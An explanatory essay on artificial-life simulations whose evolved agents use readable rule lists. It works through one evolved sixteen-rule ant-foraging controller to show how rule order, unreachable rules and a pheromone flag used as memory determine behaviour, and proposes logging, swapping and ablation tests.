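# Reading the Decision Rules of Evolved Agents: What They Show About Priorities and About Cognition

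## Evolved agents and controllers written as rules

Artificial life researchers build systems with some of the properties of living things, mostly as computer programs, and study how they behave. Some of these researchers evolve simulated animals. A program creates a small world with food in it, fills it with creatures that behave at random, and lets them live, breed and die. Offspring inherit their parents' behaviour with small random changes. After many generations, the creatures can often find food and reproduce unaided, although nobody programmed them to do so.

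Researchers call these creatures agents. An agent's controller, or policy, turns what the agent senses into an action. In many of these worlds the controller is a neural network, a web of numerical connections whose workings are very hard to follow. In a few it is a list of if-then rules or a branching series of questions, so a person can read a successful agent's controller and look for the rule behind each thing the agent does, including which action comes first when two compete.

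### A typical simulated world

*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical world of this kind. The map is a grid of 68 by 68 cells, some of them closed off. Grass grows in the open cells, each of which can hold one agent. An agent uses energy to stay alive, run its controller and act, and it regains energy by eating grass. If its energy reaches zero, it dies. An agent that is old enough and has enough energy produces an offspring if the population is below a fixed cap. The parent gives the offspring part of its energy and a copy of its controller with random changes.

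At each time step the controller receives eleven numbers, called percepts: the grass underfoot and in four directions, the presence of other agents in those directions, and the agent's own energy and age. The controller then outputs an action, here either a step in one of the four directions or staying put.

Breeding is not on that list of actions because it happens automatically once the conditions hold, so it makes no sense to ask whether these agents put breeding before eating. In other worlds, such as the one in Baptista and Costa's *Evolution of a multi-agent system in a cyclical environment* (2008), the controller has to choose to breed. The rules can show what priority an agent gives to breeding only when breeding is a choice.

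It also puts eating and breeding in competition for the same store of energy. In the basic foraging world of Baptista (2011), *Complexity and Emergence in Societies of Agents*, an agent starts life with 10 units of energy and burns 0.1 per unit of time, slightly more when it moves. A food item provides 3 units. Producing an offspring takes 12 units from the parent, of which 10 become the newborn's starting energy and 2 are lost. Agents that don't starve die at age 500. An agent that never eats therefore dies within 100 units of time, each food item extends its life by at most 30, and one offspring takes as much energy as four food items provide. A newborn has to eat before it can breed, because it starts with 10 units and breeding takes 12.

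Such worlds have since grown much larger. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) ran populations of over 60,000 agents on maps of more than a million cells. Agents again chose when to reproduce, and each had its own neural network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters.

### Selection with and without a score

Most evolutionary computing works by scoring. The experimenter writes a fitness function, which gives every candidate a number for how well it did, and the program breeds from the high scorers. In one common scheme candidate *i*, with score *f<sub>i</sub>*, becomes a parent with probability

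*p<sub>i</sub>* = *f<sub>i</sub>* / (*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f<sub>N</sub>*)

where *N* is the size of the population, so a candidate with twice the score has twice the chance. *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents* (2026) has a world of this sort. Eating food adds 50 to an agent's energy, which decides whether it lives, and a separate counter adds 10 to its fitness.

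In natural selection without a fitness function, agents leave offspring by surviving and breeding in the simulated world, rather than by earning a score defined by the experimenter. Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, argue for this approach because a score can only select for what someone wrote into it. They cite other researchers who tried and failed to evolve schooling in artificial fish, and who concluded that writing a score that captures schooling can be at least as hard as designing the controller by hand. A score is also a problem for studying what agents do first, because rewarding eating, for example, partly determines the result.

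Controllers can be under selection pressure even without a score. In *Artificial Id* (2026), each controller has a hidden clock that drains twenty times more slowly near food. When the clock runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller takes over the body. The controllers receive no reward or objective, but the paper acknowledges that unequal survival still provides a fitness criterion at the population level. The designer also influences selection by setting how much energy everything takes. Wang and colleagues even chose their map and energy settings with a scored search that favoured worlds with many long-lived agents. Any priority that evolves depends on such settings, and a different one might well have evolved if offspring had taken less energy to produce or food had been scarcer.

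Removing the fitness function does not guarantee that behaviour keeps getting richer. Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, found that evolution continued without one, but the agents' complexity soon reached a hard limit. Only a different genetic encoding produced signs of further growth.

The first population would normally die out, because random controllers seldom choose to breed when they have the resources to do so. In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, Yaeger solves this with a temporary score for things like eating, mating and living out a full lifespan. While the population cannot sustain itself, his program can add offspring of the agents that scored best. Once births alone keep the numbers up, the score is no longer used. Baptista uses no score. When fewer than 20 agents remain,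 his program copies a living one at random, or makes a new random one if none is left. Agents that live longer are more likely to be copied because they are more likely to be alive when the program picks.

In a typical run of his foraging world, good foraging appeared at around time 2,000 and improved sharply at around 19,000. The agents began to maintain their population through their own reproduction only at around 27,000. Until then, an agent that never chose to reproduce could still leave descendants, which matters when interpreting a controller from early in a run.

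### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule whose condition holds sets the action. Baptista illustrates the idea with a hand-written list for finding food. In plain words it runs:

1. If food is within reach, eat.
2. If the nearest visible food is straight ahead, move forward.
3. If it is to the left, turn left.
4. If it is to the right, turn right.

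(The printed listing has the two turns the other way round. That looks like a slip, since an agent that followed it would turn away from any food it saw to one side.)

When food is within reach and directly in front of the agent, the conditions of rules 1 and 2 both hold, and the agent eats because rule 1 comes first. A situation like this, where the order of two rules decides the action, is a conflict state. If the two rules were swapped, the agent would keep walking instead of eating. The order of rules 2, 3 and 4 relative to each other makes no difference, because the nearest food can be in only one place at a time.

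The list also has gaps. If no food is in view, no rule applies. Rule lists in machine learning, which are mostly used to sort cases into classes, end in a default answer for such situations, but this one has none. It has no rule for breeding either. If we added the rule "if energy is above 12, reproduce", its effect would depend heavily on its position. At the bottom of the list, it would fire only when the agent saw no food and had none within reach. At the top, it would fire as soon as the agent had enough energy, and in Baptista's world a parent with 12.5 units would be left with 0.5, enough for five units of time.

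A decision tree is a controller that asks a branching series of questions about percepts and ends in an action. The four-rule list becomes a tree if each condition turns into a question:

```
Is food within reach?
├─ yes: eat
└─ no: is the nearest visible food straight ahead?
   ├─ yes: move forward
   └─ no: is it to the left?
      ├─ yes: turn left
      └─ no: is it to the right?
         ├─ yes: turn right
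         └─ no: no rule applies
```

The tree is one-sided, with every "yes" ending in an action and every "no" leading to the next question. *Fairwashing* (2019) compares this shape to a comb. In the list, rule 4 looks like a statement about food on the right, but the tree shows that the agent reaches it only after three "no" answers. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) makes the general point that a rule can apply only if all the earlier conditions were false. Each rule therefore has to be read together with the conditions above it.

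Trees in general can branch on both sides of a test. A tree might first test whether energy is low, then apply different tests to hungry and well-fed agents. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) treats rule lists as a special case of decision trees, while *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) describes rule lists as a generalisation of trees. Both descriptions are right, because the relation depends on how much a single condition may contain. If each rule contains only one test, a list is a tree that branches on one side only. If a rule may join several tests with "and", any tree can be rewritten as a list, with one rule for each path from the top of the tree to an action. Priorities are easier to read from a list because its rules are written in the order in which they are checked.

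### How rules mutate

A rule list can evolve only if random changes made during copying can still leave a working list. Baptista builds each rule from one or more conditions joined by "and", plus one action. A condition tests a percept, for instance whether it is true, or whether it is equal to, less than or greater than some other value. Any combination that fits this pattern is a legal rule, even if it makes little sense. Agents in the foraging world start with 15 to 20 random rules of at most two conditions each.

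Each offspring inherits its single parent's rule list, and each of six kinds of mutation may change the list as it is passed on. The last column shows how each kind could change the four-rule list above.

| Mutation | What it does | Possible effect on the foraging list |
|---|---|---|
| Mutate Rules | Changes a percept, a test or an action inside a rule | Rule 1 becomes "if food is within reach, sleep" |
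| Mutate List | Replaces a whole rule with a new random one | Rule 4 becomes "if energy is above 12, reproduce" |
| Mutate Order | Moves a rule to the top | Rule 4 comes first, and the agent turns towards food on its right that it could already eat |
| Mutate Order 2 | Moves a rule up one place | Rule 2 overtakes rule 1, and the agent walks on when it could eat |
| Add Rule | Adds a rule | A breeding rule appears |
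| Delete Rule | Removes a rule at random | Rule 1 disappears, and the agent approaches food but never eats |

Baptista tested these operators in sets of thirty runs and compared how soon foraging and self-sustaining breeding evolved. Rates of 1 or 2 per cent worked best. When he set the first four operators to 10 per cent or more all at once, neither behaviour evolved within the time limit. Of those four, Mutate Rules did best when used alone, probably because it can alter every component of a rule and so can eventually rewrite the entire list. The two order operators made no measurable difference to each other's results. Order may still matter, because evolution can put eating above walking by rewriting two rules in place as well as by moving one.

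He also checked whether lists that can gain and lose rules accumulate useless material, as evolved programs often do. These lists ended up shorter than fixed-length lists, but the two kinds did not differ significantly in the number of used rules, meaning rules that fired at least once in the agent's life. A list can still contain rules that never fire, and their wording doesn't distinguish them from the rules that do.

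### Why some researchers chose rules

The best-known early worlds did not write their agents' controllers as rules. Yaeger expressly wanted to avoid specifying behaviour that way in PolyWorld. His agents see a strip of coloured pixels, and a neural network turns it into seven behaviours such as eating, mating and fighting. The network has no built-in meaning for a colour such as green. The strategies that evolved were given names like "frenetic joggers", for agents that always run forward, eating and mating as they go, and "edge runners", for agents that keep to the borders of the world. These names describe how the agents' behaviour looks to an observer.

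Geb, the world in Channon and Damper's *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, is simpler still, with no food or energy. Agents on a small grid can reproduce, fight, turn either way or move forward, and they die only when another agent kills them or a newborn takes their place. The first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to fight and reproduce at the same time. Some "rebels" then evolved that turned to face these agents and attacked them. The researchers could trace how this worked in one rebel, because its network took input from the signals that the circling agents used to keep one another active. But they had picked that rebel for its clarity. Most rebels had larger networks, many of which the researchers could not analyse in detail. They found out what agents were doing mainly by watching the simulation, and could say little even about the behaviour of later species.

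Channon and Damper accepted the difficulty of reading neural networks because a single mutation usually wrecks a computer program, whereas a neural network tends to degrade gently, which leaves evolution with working variants to select from. They still recommended that future systems make behaviour transparent to human observers. Baptista, who noted the trouble with reading Geb, made readability one of the two main aims of his own design and chose rule lists for that purpose. With the standard settings, all thirty runs of his foraging world evolved both foraging and sustained breeding, so rules are not too brittle to evolve in a simple world. A foraging task cannot show whether they would still work over the long increase in complexity that Channon and Damper had in mind.

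A rule about food on the left is easy to read partly because the designer supplied "food on the left" as a ready-made percept. This also limits the agent, which can only evolve behaviour that the designer's vocabulary can express. PolyWorld's networks received raw pixels instead and had to develop their own ways of using them.

Readability is so far a design aim rather than a proven benefit. Baptista reports, plausibly, that being able to read the rules was especially useful when unexpected behaviours appeared. But his foraging experiments measure how soon behaviours evolve and how long the lists grow, not whether someone who reads a list predicts the agent better than someone who watches it. A four-rule list that a person wrote as an illustration is an easy test of readability. The lists that evolve for harder tasks, such as the ant-like foraging in the same thesis, are longer and less tidy.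 Some controllers are even harder to interpret, like the decision trees in the New Ties project, whose weights change as the agent learns. Where the controller is a neural network, researchers can use distillation, which fits a small readable controller to the network's recorded choices but introduces its own errors.

A readable controller shows which action an agent puts first. If its breeding rule stands above its eating rule, the agent will breed first whenever both apply. This is a claim about behaviour, and we can check it by running the agent. It is harder to tell whether the order of the rules reveals anything about a mind, because it remains to be shown that the agent wants offspring or anything else.

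## Reading one evolved rule list line by line

Baptista's thesis includes the complete sixteen-rule list of one evolved agent, with a short interpretation. The agent comes from a world modelled on how ants look for food, which he built in his simulation framework, BitBang. The list is short enough to work through by hand, and doing so confirms most of his interpretation but also reveals something he does not mention.

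### The ant world

In the ant world, all the food lies in one round patch instead of being scattered over the whole terrain, as it is in the basic foraging world. The terrain is a walled square, 1,000 units on each side. Every agent starts life at a nest near one corner, and the patch is near the opposite corner, about 990 units away. Agents can see food up to 100 units away, within an angle of 100 degrees, so they cannot see any from the nest. They can eat food within 20 units.

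Energy works mostly as it does in the basic foraging world, and agents again die at age 500. A newborn has enough energy to last 100 units of time, so it has that long to find the patch.

The controller receives six percepts:

- the agent's energy
- the direction of the nearest visible food, coded as 0 for none, 1 for left, 2 for straight ahead and 3 for right
- whether any food is within reach
- the direction of the strongest pheromone nearby, with the same coding
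- whether the agent is currently laying pheromone
- a random whole number from 0 to 3

Real ants mark trails to food with a chemical called pheromone. Here, pheromone is a number stored for each small patch of ground, and it falls steadily to represent evaporation. The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right, sleep, eat or reproduce. It also has an action called "place pheromone". Using it once makes the agent start laying pheromone, and using it again makes it stop.

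Baptista ran this world under six conditions, thirty times each. He counted a run as successful if the agents evolved both foraging and reproduction.

| Experiment | Time limit | Rules per agent | Most conditions per rule | Food items | Successful runs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 15–20 | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 15–20 | 2 | 100 | 13 |
| 3 | 500,000 | 20–30 | 3 | 100 | 11 |
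| 4 | 500,000 | 30–40 | 3 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 5,000,000 | 15–20 | 2 | 100 | 30 |
| 6 | 500,000 | 15–20 | 2 | 200 | 27 |

More time and more food both helped a lot, but longer lists did not. Baptista concludes that fifteen to twenty rules are enough for the behaviours that evolved here.

The printed list comes from a run of experiment 2, one of the 13 successful runs. In that run, the agents began to gather food at around time 80,000 and to maintain their numbers by breeding at around 150,000. This agent was born at time 499,211, after its ancestors had depended on their own breeding for about 350,000 units of time, or at least 700 lifetimes. Its breeding rule is therefore much better evidence than one from early in a run, when the program was still copying agents that never bred. However, Baptista chose this agent as an example of good foraging, so it is not typical. Many of the roughly 250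 agents alive at the time never reached the food.

### The sixteen rules

Here is the list in plain words, with the energy values rounded. "Flag" stands for whether the agent is currently laying pheromone.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | energy is above 18.46 | reproduce |
| 2 | food is within reach | eat |
| 3 | food direction is above 1 (ahead or right) | move forward |
| 4 | the flag is on | turn left |
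| 5 | food direction is 1 (left) | switch the flag |
| 6 | the flag is on | switch the flag |
| 7 | food direction is below the random number | move forward |
| 8 | energy is above 25.01 | move forward |
| 9 | the random number is 2 | reproduce |
| 10 | food is within reach | turn right |
| 11 | the random number equals energy | move forward |
| 12 | food direction is 0 (none in view) | turn left |
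| 13 | energy is above 34.52 | turn right |
| 14 | the flag is on | eat |
| 15 | energy is below energy | turn right |
| 16 | the flag is on | reproduce |

In Baptista's reading, the agent's first priority is to reproduce, which it does whenever it has more than about 18.5 units of energy. Its second is to eat, which it does whenever food is within reach. The remaining rules control movement. If there is food ahead or to the right, the agent moves forward (rule 3). If there is food to the left, it turns left (rules 4 and 5 together). If it sees no food, rules 7 and 12 produce a random walk, a path whose direction changes by chance. The food direction is then 0, so rule 7 fires when the random number is 1, 2 or 3, or three times in four. Otherwise the agent turns left.

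Rule 7 compares a direction with a random number. This odd comparison works because both happen to be numbers between 0 and 3. Rule 3 also treats the direction codes as quantities. "Above 1" covers both "ahead" and "right", so the agent walks straight on when the food is to its right. Baptista calls this less than ideal but good enough.

The geometry suggests why turning only left is good enough: an agent that does so can still face in every direction. As it turns, food comes into view at the left edge and drifts towards the middle. Once the food is straight ahead, rule 3 takes the agent to it. If the agent walks past food on its right and loses sight of it, enough left turns will bring the food back into view on the left.

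### The energy behind rule 1

A birth uses 12 units of energy, as before, and rule 1 fires only above 18.46, so the parent keeps at least 6.46 units, enough for about 65 units of time without food. This threshold is much more cautious than the minimum of 12, which could leave the parent with nothing.

Energy rises only through eating, by 3 units at a time, so an agent has at most 21.46 units when it crosses the threshold. Rule 1 then fires the next time the program runs through the list. After the birth, the parent has between 6.46 and 9.46 units and needs at least four more meals before it can breed again. A young agent that reaches the patch with 5 units left needs five meals before its first birth.

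This qualifies the statement that reproduction comes first. The agent is above the threshold only for the moment between a meal and a birth. Otherwise, rule 1 does not apply, and eating is the highest rule that can fire. An observer would mostly see the agent search and eat, and occasionally give birth right after a meal.

### Conflict states

The conflict states for breeding and eating are those in which the agent has more than 18.46 units of energy and food within reach.

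A logical test for finding such states comes from work on rules used for classification. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, study rule sets, in which the rules have no order. They say that two rules overlap if some possible case satisfies both, and they call the overlap negative if the two rules give different answers. If *C<sub>i</sub>* and *C<sub>j</sub>* are the conditions of the two rules, and *B* is everything known about which cases are possible, the rules overlap exactly when

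*B* and *C<sub>i</sub>* and *C<sub>j</sub>*

can all be true together. *B* matters because percepts are often related. For instance, the nearest food cannot be on the left and on the right at once. In an unordered set a negative overlap is a defect, since something else has to break the tie. In a rule list the order breaks it, and each negative overlap is a place where the order tells us something about the agent's behaviour.

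Baptista's reading uses seven of the sixteen rules (1 to 5, 7 and 12), which form 21 pairs. Going through the pairs by hand shows that 16 have conflict states. Two more overlap but lead to the same action, such as rules 4 and 12, which both turn the agent left. The last three pairs can never apply together. For example, rules 3 and 5 require food in different directions.

Swapping rules 1 and 2 would change the agent's behavior only where food is dense. The agent crosses the threshold by eating. If no other item lies within 20 units at that point, rule 2 no longer applies, and the agent breeds next under either order.

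Suppose that an agent has 19 units of energy and four food items within reach, and ignore the small cost of staying alive. The actions would run like this:

| | Actions in order | Energy after each |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 first, as printed | reproduce, eat four times, reproduce | 7, 10, 13, 16, 19, 7 |
| Rule 2 first | eat four times, reproduce twice | 22, 25, 28, 31, 19, 7 |

Both agents end up with two offspring and 7 units of energy, so in this case the priority affects only the timing. The first child arrives before the four meals with the printed order and after them with the swapped order.

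Timing can still matter. About 250 agents compete for 100 food items, so an item that an agent leaves until after a birth may be gone. But under the swapped order, an agent that always had food within reach would never breed, and might die of old age with a large store of energy. We cannot tell from the list which effect is larger, or whether natural selection favoured the printed order because of either one. Rule 1 may simply have been at the top in the first ancestor that foraged well.

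Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* offers another way to understand why "reproduce" stands above "eat". It describes ordered rule lists that a programmer writes by hand to steer a robot towards a goal. As in BitBang, the program looks for the first true condition from the top. The programmer works backwards from the goal, which is the top condition, and each action further down is meant to make some higher condition true. In Nilsson's example, a robot has to grab a bar. The top rule checks whether it already holds the bar. The rules below that are, in order, for grabbing the bar when the robot is in the right place, moving to the right place, and turning until it faces a suitable direction.

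The evolved list has much the same structure. Eating raises energy, which in time makes rule 1's condition true. Moving forward brings food within reach, as rule 2 requires. Turning left brings food in front of the agent, as rule 3 requires, and the random walk brings food into view. On this reading, breeding is at the top because it is the last step in a chain, so the order does not show that breeding matters more than eating.

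The parallel is incomplete. Nilsson's top rule does nothing because the robot has reached its goal, whereas rule 1 uses up the energy that made it fire, and the cycle starts again. Also, nobody designed the evolved list by working backwards. But both readings predict the same action in every conflict state, so watching this agent cannot show which is better.

### Rules that can never fire

Nine of the sixteen rules play no part in Baptista's interpretation. For seven of them, logic alone shows that they can never fire.

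- Rules 6, 14 and 16 need the flag to be on, and rule 4 catches every such case first.
- Rules 8 and 13 need more than 25.01 and 34.52 units of energy. Any agent with that much also has more than 18.46, so rule 1 fires instead.
- Rule 10 has the same condition as rule 2.
- Rule 15 requires energy to be below itself, which is impossible. It would be useless even at the top of the list.

The last four of the sixteen rules are unreachable for another reason. The food direction is always 0, 1, 2 or 3. Rule 3 deals with 2 and 3, rule 5 deals with 1 if no earlier rule has fired, and rule 12 deals with 0. So some rule always fires at or before rule 12, and the rules below it can never fire, whatever they contain. This list therefore always gives an action, unlike the hand-written foraging list, which gave none when food was out of view.

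Rules 14 and 16 have no effect on what the agent does, but a reader who skipped this check could be badly misled by them. Rule 16 looks like a second breeding rule, linked to pheromone, and someone who counted rules might conclude that the agent breeds in three different situations. Rule 14 seems to connect laying pheromone with eating.

The general test is that rule *i* can fire only if

*B* and *C<sub>i</sub>* and not *C*<sub>1</sub> and not *C*<sub>2</sub> … and not *C*<sub>*i*−1</sub>

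can all be true together. Siala and colleagues use a test of this form to find out whether the default rule of a rule set, which applies when no other rule does, can ever come into play.

For this list the test is easy. Each rule has a single condition and, leaving rule 11 aside, only 256 combinations of percepts make a difference to the rules. Longer lists with several conditions per rule can be much harder to test. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves that deciding whether a rule list can ever give a particular answer is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every such problem in polynomial time. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a rule list by converting each of the puzzle's requirements into a rule that fires when the requirement is broken. The default rule at the bottom can then fire only if some case meets all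 the requirements, so finding out whether it can fire means solving the puzzle. In practice, software for solving logic puzzles worked well on the rule lists tested in the paper. For a long list, such software is a safer choice than checking by eye.

That leaves rules 9 and 11, which both involve the random number. Rule 9 makes the agent reproduce if the number is 2. The program reaches rule 9 only if no food is in view and rule 7 has failed, and rule 7 fails only if the number is 0. If the number stays the same for a whole pass through the list, it cannot also be 2, so rule 9 never fires. If the program instead draws a new number for each rule that uses one, rule 9 fires in one in sixteen (a quarter of a quarter) of the passes in which the agent sees no food and has its flag off.

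The claim that the agent breeds above 18.46 units of energy would then be incomplete, because rule 9 has no energy threshold. A young agent would be unaffected, since it does not have enough energy to give birth until it has eaten. But an older agent could breed with barely more energy than a birth takes.

The thesis is unclear about whether the random percept is redrawn for every rule or once per pass. In its description of the ant world, the percept takes a new random number "each time it is evaluated", which suggests a fresh draw for every rule. In its description of the ready-made random percept in BitBang, the value changes "on each update", which could mean once per pass. The number of used rules favours a single draw. Baptista reports seven used rules for agents in this run that reach the food, the same number that his interpretation covers. With fresh draws, rule 9 would have a 96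 per cent chance of firing at least once in fifty passes without food in view, so it would normally have been an eighth used rule, even if it had no effect. The source code could settle the matter, since SourceForge's *BitBang* (2008) lists the framework under an open-source licence.

Rule 11 is less of a problem. If the random number is drawn only once, it is 0 by that point, and an agent with 0 energy is dead. With fresh draws, the agent's energy would have to be exactly 1, 2 or 3, which would almost never happen because energy falls continuously.

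### Following the pheromone flag

What follows is a derivation from the printed list. Baptista does not report it as a finding.

In his interpretation, the agent turns left when there is food to its left, but no single rule does this. Suppose the flag is off and food appears on the left, out of reach. Rules 3 and 4 do not apply, so rule 5 fires and uses one action to switch the flag on. On the next pass, rule 4 applies because the flag is on, and the agent turns left.

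Once the flag is on, it stays on for the rest of the agent's life. Only rules 5 and 6 can switch it, and both come below rule 4, which now catches every case that would otherwise reach them. Rules 7 and 12, which produced the random walk, can no longer fire either.

So the agent behaves in two ways, depending on whether it has ever reached rule 5. In this table, the first row that applies determines the action, and the random number stays the same throughout a pass.

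| Situation | Flag off | Flag on |
|---|---|---|
| Energy is above 18.46 | reproduce | reproduce |
| Food is within reach | eat | eat |
| Food is ahead or to the right | move forward | move forward |
| Food is to the left | switch the flag on | turn left |
| No food is in view | move forward (3 in 4) or turn left (1 in 4) | turn left |

The important difference is in the bottom row. With the flag on, an agent that sees no food turns left on the spot until some comes into view. The random walk in Baptista's interpretation does occur, but only in the first part of the agent's life. The flag must be off at birth, since an agent born with it on would turn in circles at the nest until it starved.

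Most agents that find the patch probably switch the flag on soon afterwards, because each left turn of the random walk tends to bring food into view from the left. From then on, turning on the spot is a reasonable way to search, because a full turn lets the agent see everything within 100 units and the program keeps adding food to the patch. An agent that walked on at random might leave the patch and never find it again. But if no food came into view, a turning agent would keep turning until it starved, even if there was plenty of food 150 units away.

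Campeau, Simons and Stevens (2024) found a similar pattern in a model of foraging in which any distribution of move lengths could evolve. Their foragers always evolved intermittent search, a mixture of frequent local walks and occasional long moves. Baptista's agent also has a wide-ranging search and a local one, but once it switches from the first to the second, it can never go back. This makes sense only in a world with a single patch of food that never runs out for good.

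The flag works as one bit of memory, which records whether the agent has ever gone through rule 5. This memory lies outside the rule list, which never changes during the agent's life but contains an action that sets the flag and a condition that tests it. Two agents with the same rules, energy and surroundings can therefore act differently because of what happened to them earlier. Baptista mentions storing something in memory as an example of an action that a designer might give an agent. He did not include such an action in the ant world, but the pheromone switch came to serve as memory.

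The action's name, "place pheromone", obscures this because it suggests communication. The agent does lay pheromone for as long as the flag is on, but none of the sixteen rules tests the direction of pheromone, so the agent cannot respond to a trail, whether its own or another agent's. This fits Baptista's general conclusion that his agents did not use pheromone to communicate. He suggests they had no need to, because they eat food where they find it, whereas real ants carry it back to the nest.

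In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised names of this kind, which he called "wishful mnemonics" (discussed in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). Programmers who label parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL are assuming what they ought to show. He advised them to call the part something like G0034 and see whether they could still persuade anyone that it understood anything.

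The advice works well here. If we rename the action "switch G0034" and the percept "G0034 is on", the names no longer suggest communication, and the obvious question is which rules set G0034 and which test it. The original name correctly describes what the action does to the ground and misleads only about what it does for this agent. "Eat" and "reproduce" are safer names because the program defines them by their effects on energy and on the number of agents, but they may still suggest hunger or a wish for offspring, which nothing in the list describes.

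The derivation depends on the "place pheromone" action being a switch, as the thesis says, and on nothing outside the list resetting the flag. If the derivation is right, once the agent has switched the flag on, it should never again move forward when there is no food in view. A recording of the agent could contradict this prediction.

### A procedure for reading a rule list

The same steps can be used on other lists in which the first matching rule decides the action.

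1. Write down the possible values of every percept and the exact effect of every action. Include effects on the agent itself, such as a change in energy or a flag.
2. Replace suggestive names with neutral ones until the analysis is finished.
3. Add to each rule the requirement that all earlier conditions are false. Cross out any rule that can then never fire, and use a logic solver if the list is too long to check by hand.
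4. Check whether the remaining rules cover every possible situation. If they don't, find out what the agent does when no rule applies.
5. Find out how often the program updates any random percept. If the documentation is unclear, work through both possibilities.
6. For each pair of remaining rules with different actions, describe the situations in which both conditions hold. Only these conflict states show a priority.
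7. Work out how often the agent is likely to be in each conflict state, using the costs and distances of its world. A priority that seldom comes into play explains little of the behaviour.
8. List everything that one rule can set and another can test. Write out the agent's behaviour separately for each value, and check whether it can change back.
9. Turn the reading into predictions about particular situations, including at least one that would surprise somebody who had only skimmed the list.

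## Testing whether a reading is right

The line-by-line reading of Baptista's agent ended with predictions that several kinds of experiment can test. A recording may confirm that the agent breeds right after a meal, but finding out which rule makes it do so requires changing the rules. No experiment on a single agent can show why its lineage kept those rules, since that is a question about evolution.

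### Counting the rules that fire

The easiest check is to log which rule fires on each pass through the list. By this kind of count, agents that reached the food in Baptista's ant-world run used seven rules. The average for the whole population was lower.

The number of rules an agent uses depends on what happens to it as well as on its list. With the printed list, an agent that starves before it sees any food uses only rules 7 and 12, while a sibling that reaches the patch and breeds uses all seven. In this run the average number of used rules rose while the length of the lists stayed stable, and Baptista takes this as a sign of more complex behaviour. That may be right, but the average would also rise if more agents with unchanged lists reached the food.

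A rule counts as used if it fires even once in an agent's lifetime, so a used rule may hardly matter. A rule that has never fired may still do so in a situation the agent has not yet met, and only logic can show that it never will. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a similar problem with evolved formulas and programs. Some programs failed on new cases but succeeded after being simplified, probably because they had contained surplus code that had no effect in training but caused errors later.

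### Bloat and neutral rules

Bloat is growth in an evolved program that adds nothing to what the program does. It is common in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. Early studies found that most of the code in such programs had no effect, according to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025). Bloat can make rules hard to follow even if the notation is readable. Experimenters can penalise size, but *EvoSpeak* (2025) warns that a strong penalty may discard pieces that evolution could have built on.

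Baptista found no bloat in the basic foraging world. Lists that could gain and lose rules ended up shorter (p = 0.00005). The number of used rules did not differ significantly (p = 0.0935), though this does not show that the numbers were equal.

In *The Struggle for Existence*, Stevenson (2023) studied foraging agents that also evolve without a fitness function. Each agent runs a program of up to 27 one-letter instructions for looking, moving and reproducing, and can execute only a few of them per turn. When the limit was one instruction per turn and births used up energy, programs grew until they filled the memory. The agents executed the added instructions, which were moves, and the longer programs did better, so the growth was not bloat. Programs with surplus code that took up execution time were at a disadvantage, and leaner ones displaced them.

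Bloat did evolve in an unusual setting where agents gave up nothing to reproduce and every agent died within its first turn. One run allowed only two instructions per turn, so nothing after the second instruction ever ran. The program XM (reproduce, then move) dominated for about 20,000 generations. Longer programs then displaced it, although they executed the same two instructions.

The surplus code protected the working code from mutation. If a mutation changes one randomly chosen instruction, it always hits one of the two working instructions in a two-instruction program, but only 2 times in 27 in a full-length one. When Stevenson gave every instruction its own chance of mutating, the longer programs lost their advantage.

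A rule is neutral if selection neither favours nor opposes it. Stevenson's result means that a rule can have no effect on behaviour and still not be neutral, because it may shield other rules from mutation. Whether this happens in BitBang depends on whether its mutation rates apply to whole lists or to single rules. Lists shrank in the foraging world, which suggests that any shielding effect was weak there.

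### Recording conflicts and swapping rules

Measuring how often the order of two rules decides the action requires the program to test every condition on every pass, even after one has come out true. The log then shows each pass on which one rule fired while a later rule with a different action also applied. If the program draws a new random number for each test, the extra tests need a separate stream of random numbers, or the logging will change what the agent does.

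The log for Baptista's agent should contain few conflicts between breeding and eating. Each conflict ends in a birth, which takes the agent below the energy threshold, so there can be no more conflicts than births. The order of the rules helps keep the count low, because if rules 1 and 2 were swapped, an agent surrounded by food would stay above the threshold and face the same conflict at every meal. A low count therefore shows that the order seldom matters in the agent's actual life, but it could matter often if the rules were in a different order.

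Swapping two rules is the most direct test of a priority, because both rules stay in the list and only their order changes. The two versions of the agent should start from the same saved state with the same random numbers, so that the first difference in their actions is due to the swap. Later differences are harder to interpret, because the agents soon have different amounts of energy and different surroundings.

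It is best to swap adjacent rules, because that reverses the order of only one pair. Swapping two rules that are *d* places apart reverses 2*d* − 1 pairs. Swapping rules 2 and 5, for example, reverses five pairs, any of which could be responsible for a change in behaviour.

### Removing a rule

Ablation means removing or altering one rule and running the agent again to see what changes. The reading should predict the result beforehand. Rule 4 in Baptista's list, which turns the agent left when the pheromone flag is on, makes a good test. The full reading predicts that, without this rule, the agent will freeze when food is on its left and out of reach, because rule 5 will keep switching the flag on and off until the nearest food lies in another direction. Someone who had only skimmed the list might instead expect the agent to ignore food on its left.

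A fair comparison changes only the part being tested. *Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control* (2026) tests intact and damaged robot controllers on matched trials with the same random noise, and without retraining the damaged ones. Keeping the noise the same takes some care in a simulated world, because removing a rule that draws a random number shifts every later draw. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, avoided this by replacing each disabled instruction with a dummy that drew as many random numbers as the original.

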